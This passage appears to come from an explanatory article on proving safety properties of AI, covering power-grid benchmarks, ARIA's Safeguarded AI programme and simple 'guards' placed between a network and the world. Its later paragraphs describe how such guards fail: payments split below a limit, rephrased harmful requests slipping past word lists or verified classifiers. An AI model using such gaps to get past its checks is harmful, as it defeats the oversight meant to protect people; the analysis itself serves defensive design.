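Supporters have a better case in engineering, where people already agree on many of the rules. One of the competition's benchmarks checks a network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. The benchmark's properties limit how far the plan can violate the rules on power balance, voltage, generator output and transmission line load. But the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they allow don't exactly match physical laws.

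The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has supported work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the programme's funding at £59 million. In April 2025, nine research teams were starting work on quantitative safety guarantees for particular industries. One of the two Oxford teams planned to coordinate batteries, heat pumps and electric vehicles on the British grid, beginning with "rigorous safety specifications". The other planned to work on AI that manages business processes.

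Dickson's objections are much stronger against a general-purpose assistant than against a grid controller. The main disagreement is about how much safety narrow systems can provide. Proofs for grid controllers would make the grid safer, but they wouldn't restrain a general-purpose system that someone else runs without a proof.

### Proving properties of a guard

Developers can also leave the network unverified and put a simple program, a guard, between it and the outside world. The network proposes an action, and the guard either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. A proof about the guard holds whatever the network does and however large it is.

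Suppose a network controls a car's speed. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. The guard brakes whenever the distance to an obstacle ahead falls to this value. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. Proving that the guard follows this rule is easy compared with proving anything about the network.

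The proof assumes that the brakes deliver that deceleration, even on ice, and that the measured distance is correct. If a camera and a second network measure the distance, the guarantee again depends on a learned component. If that network estimates 50 metres when a stationary obstacle is 45 metres away, the guard brakes as proved and the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A radar or a safety margin would help, but no margin is enough if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether.

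Guards can also work well for software agents when the rule concerns actions instead of meaning. A program can enforce "delete nothing outside this folder" without interpreting the agent's reason for deleting a file. But a guard that only blocks single payments above £100 lets through a hundred payments of £99, so the rule should also limit the total. A strict guard also blocks some legitimate actions, and the proof doesn't show how often.

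Building a simple guard for a language model's output is much harder. A list of banned words is easy to verify, but it misses harmful answers phrased in other words and blocks harmless ones that contain a banned word. A guard that judges meaning is again a learned checker. safeNLP's designers suggest that small verified classifiers could screen the inputs to larger language systems, but a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording could fall outside the verified regions of the classifier's input space and get through.
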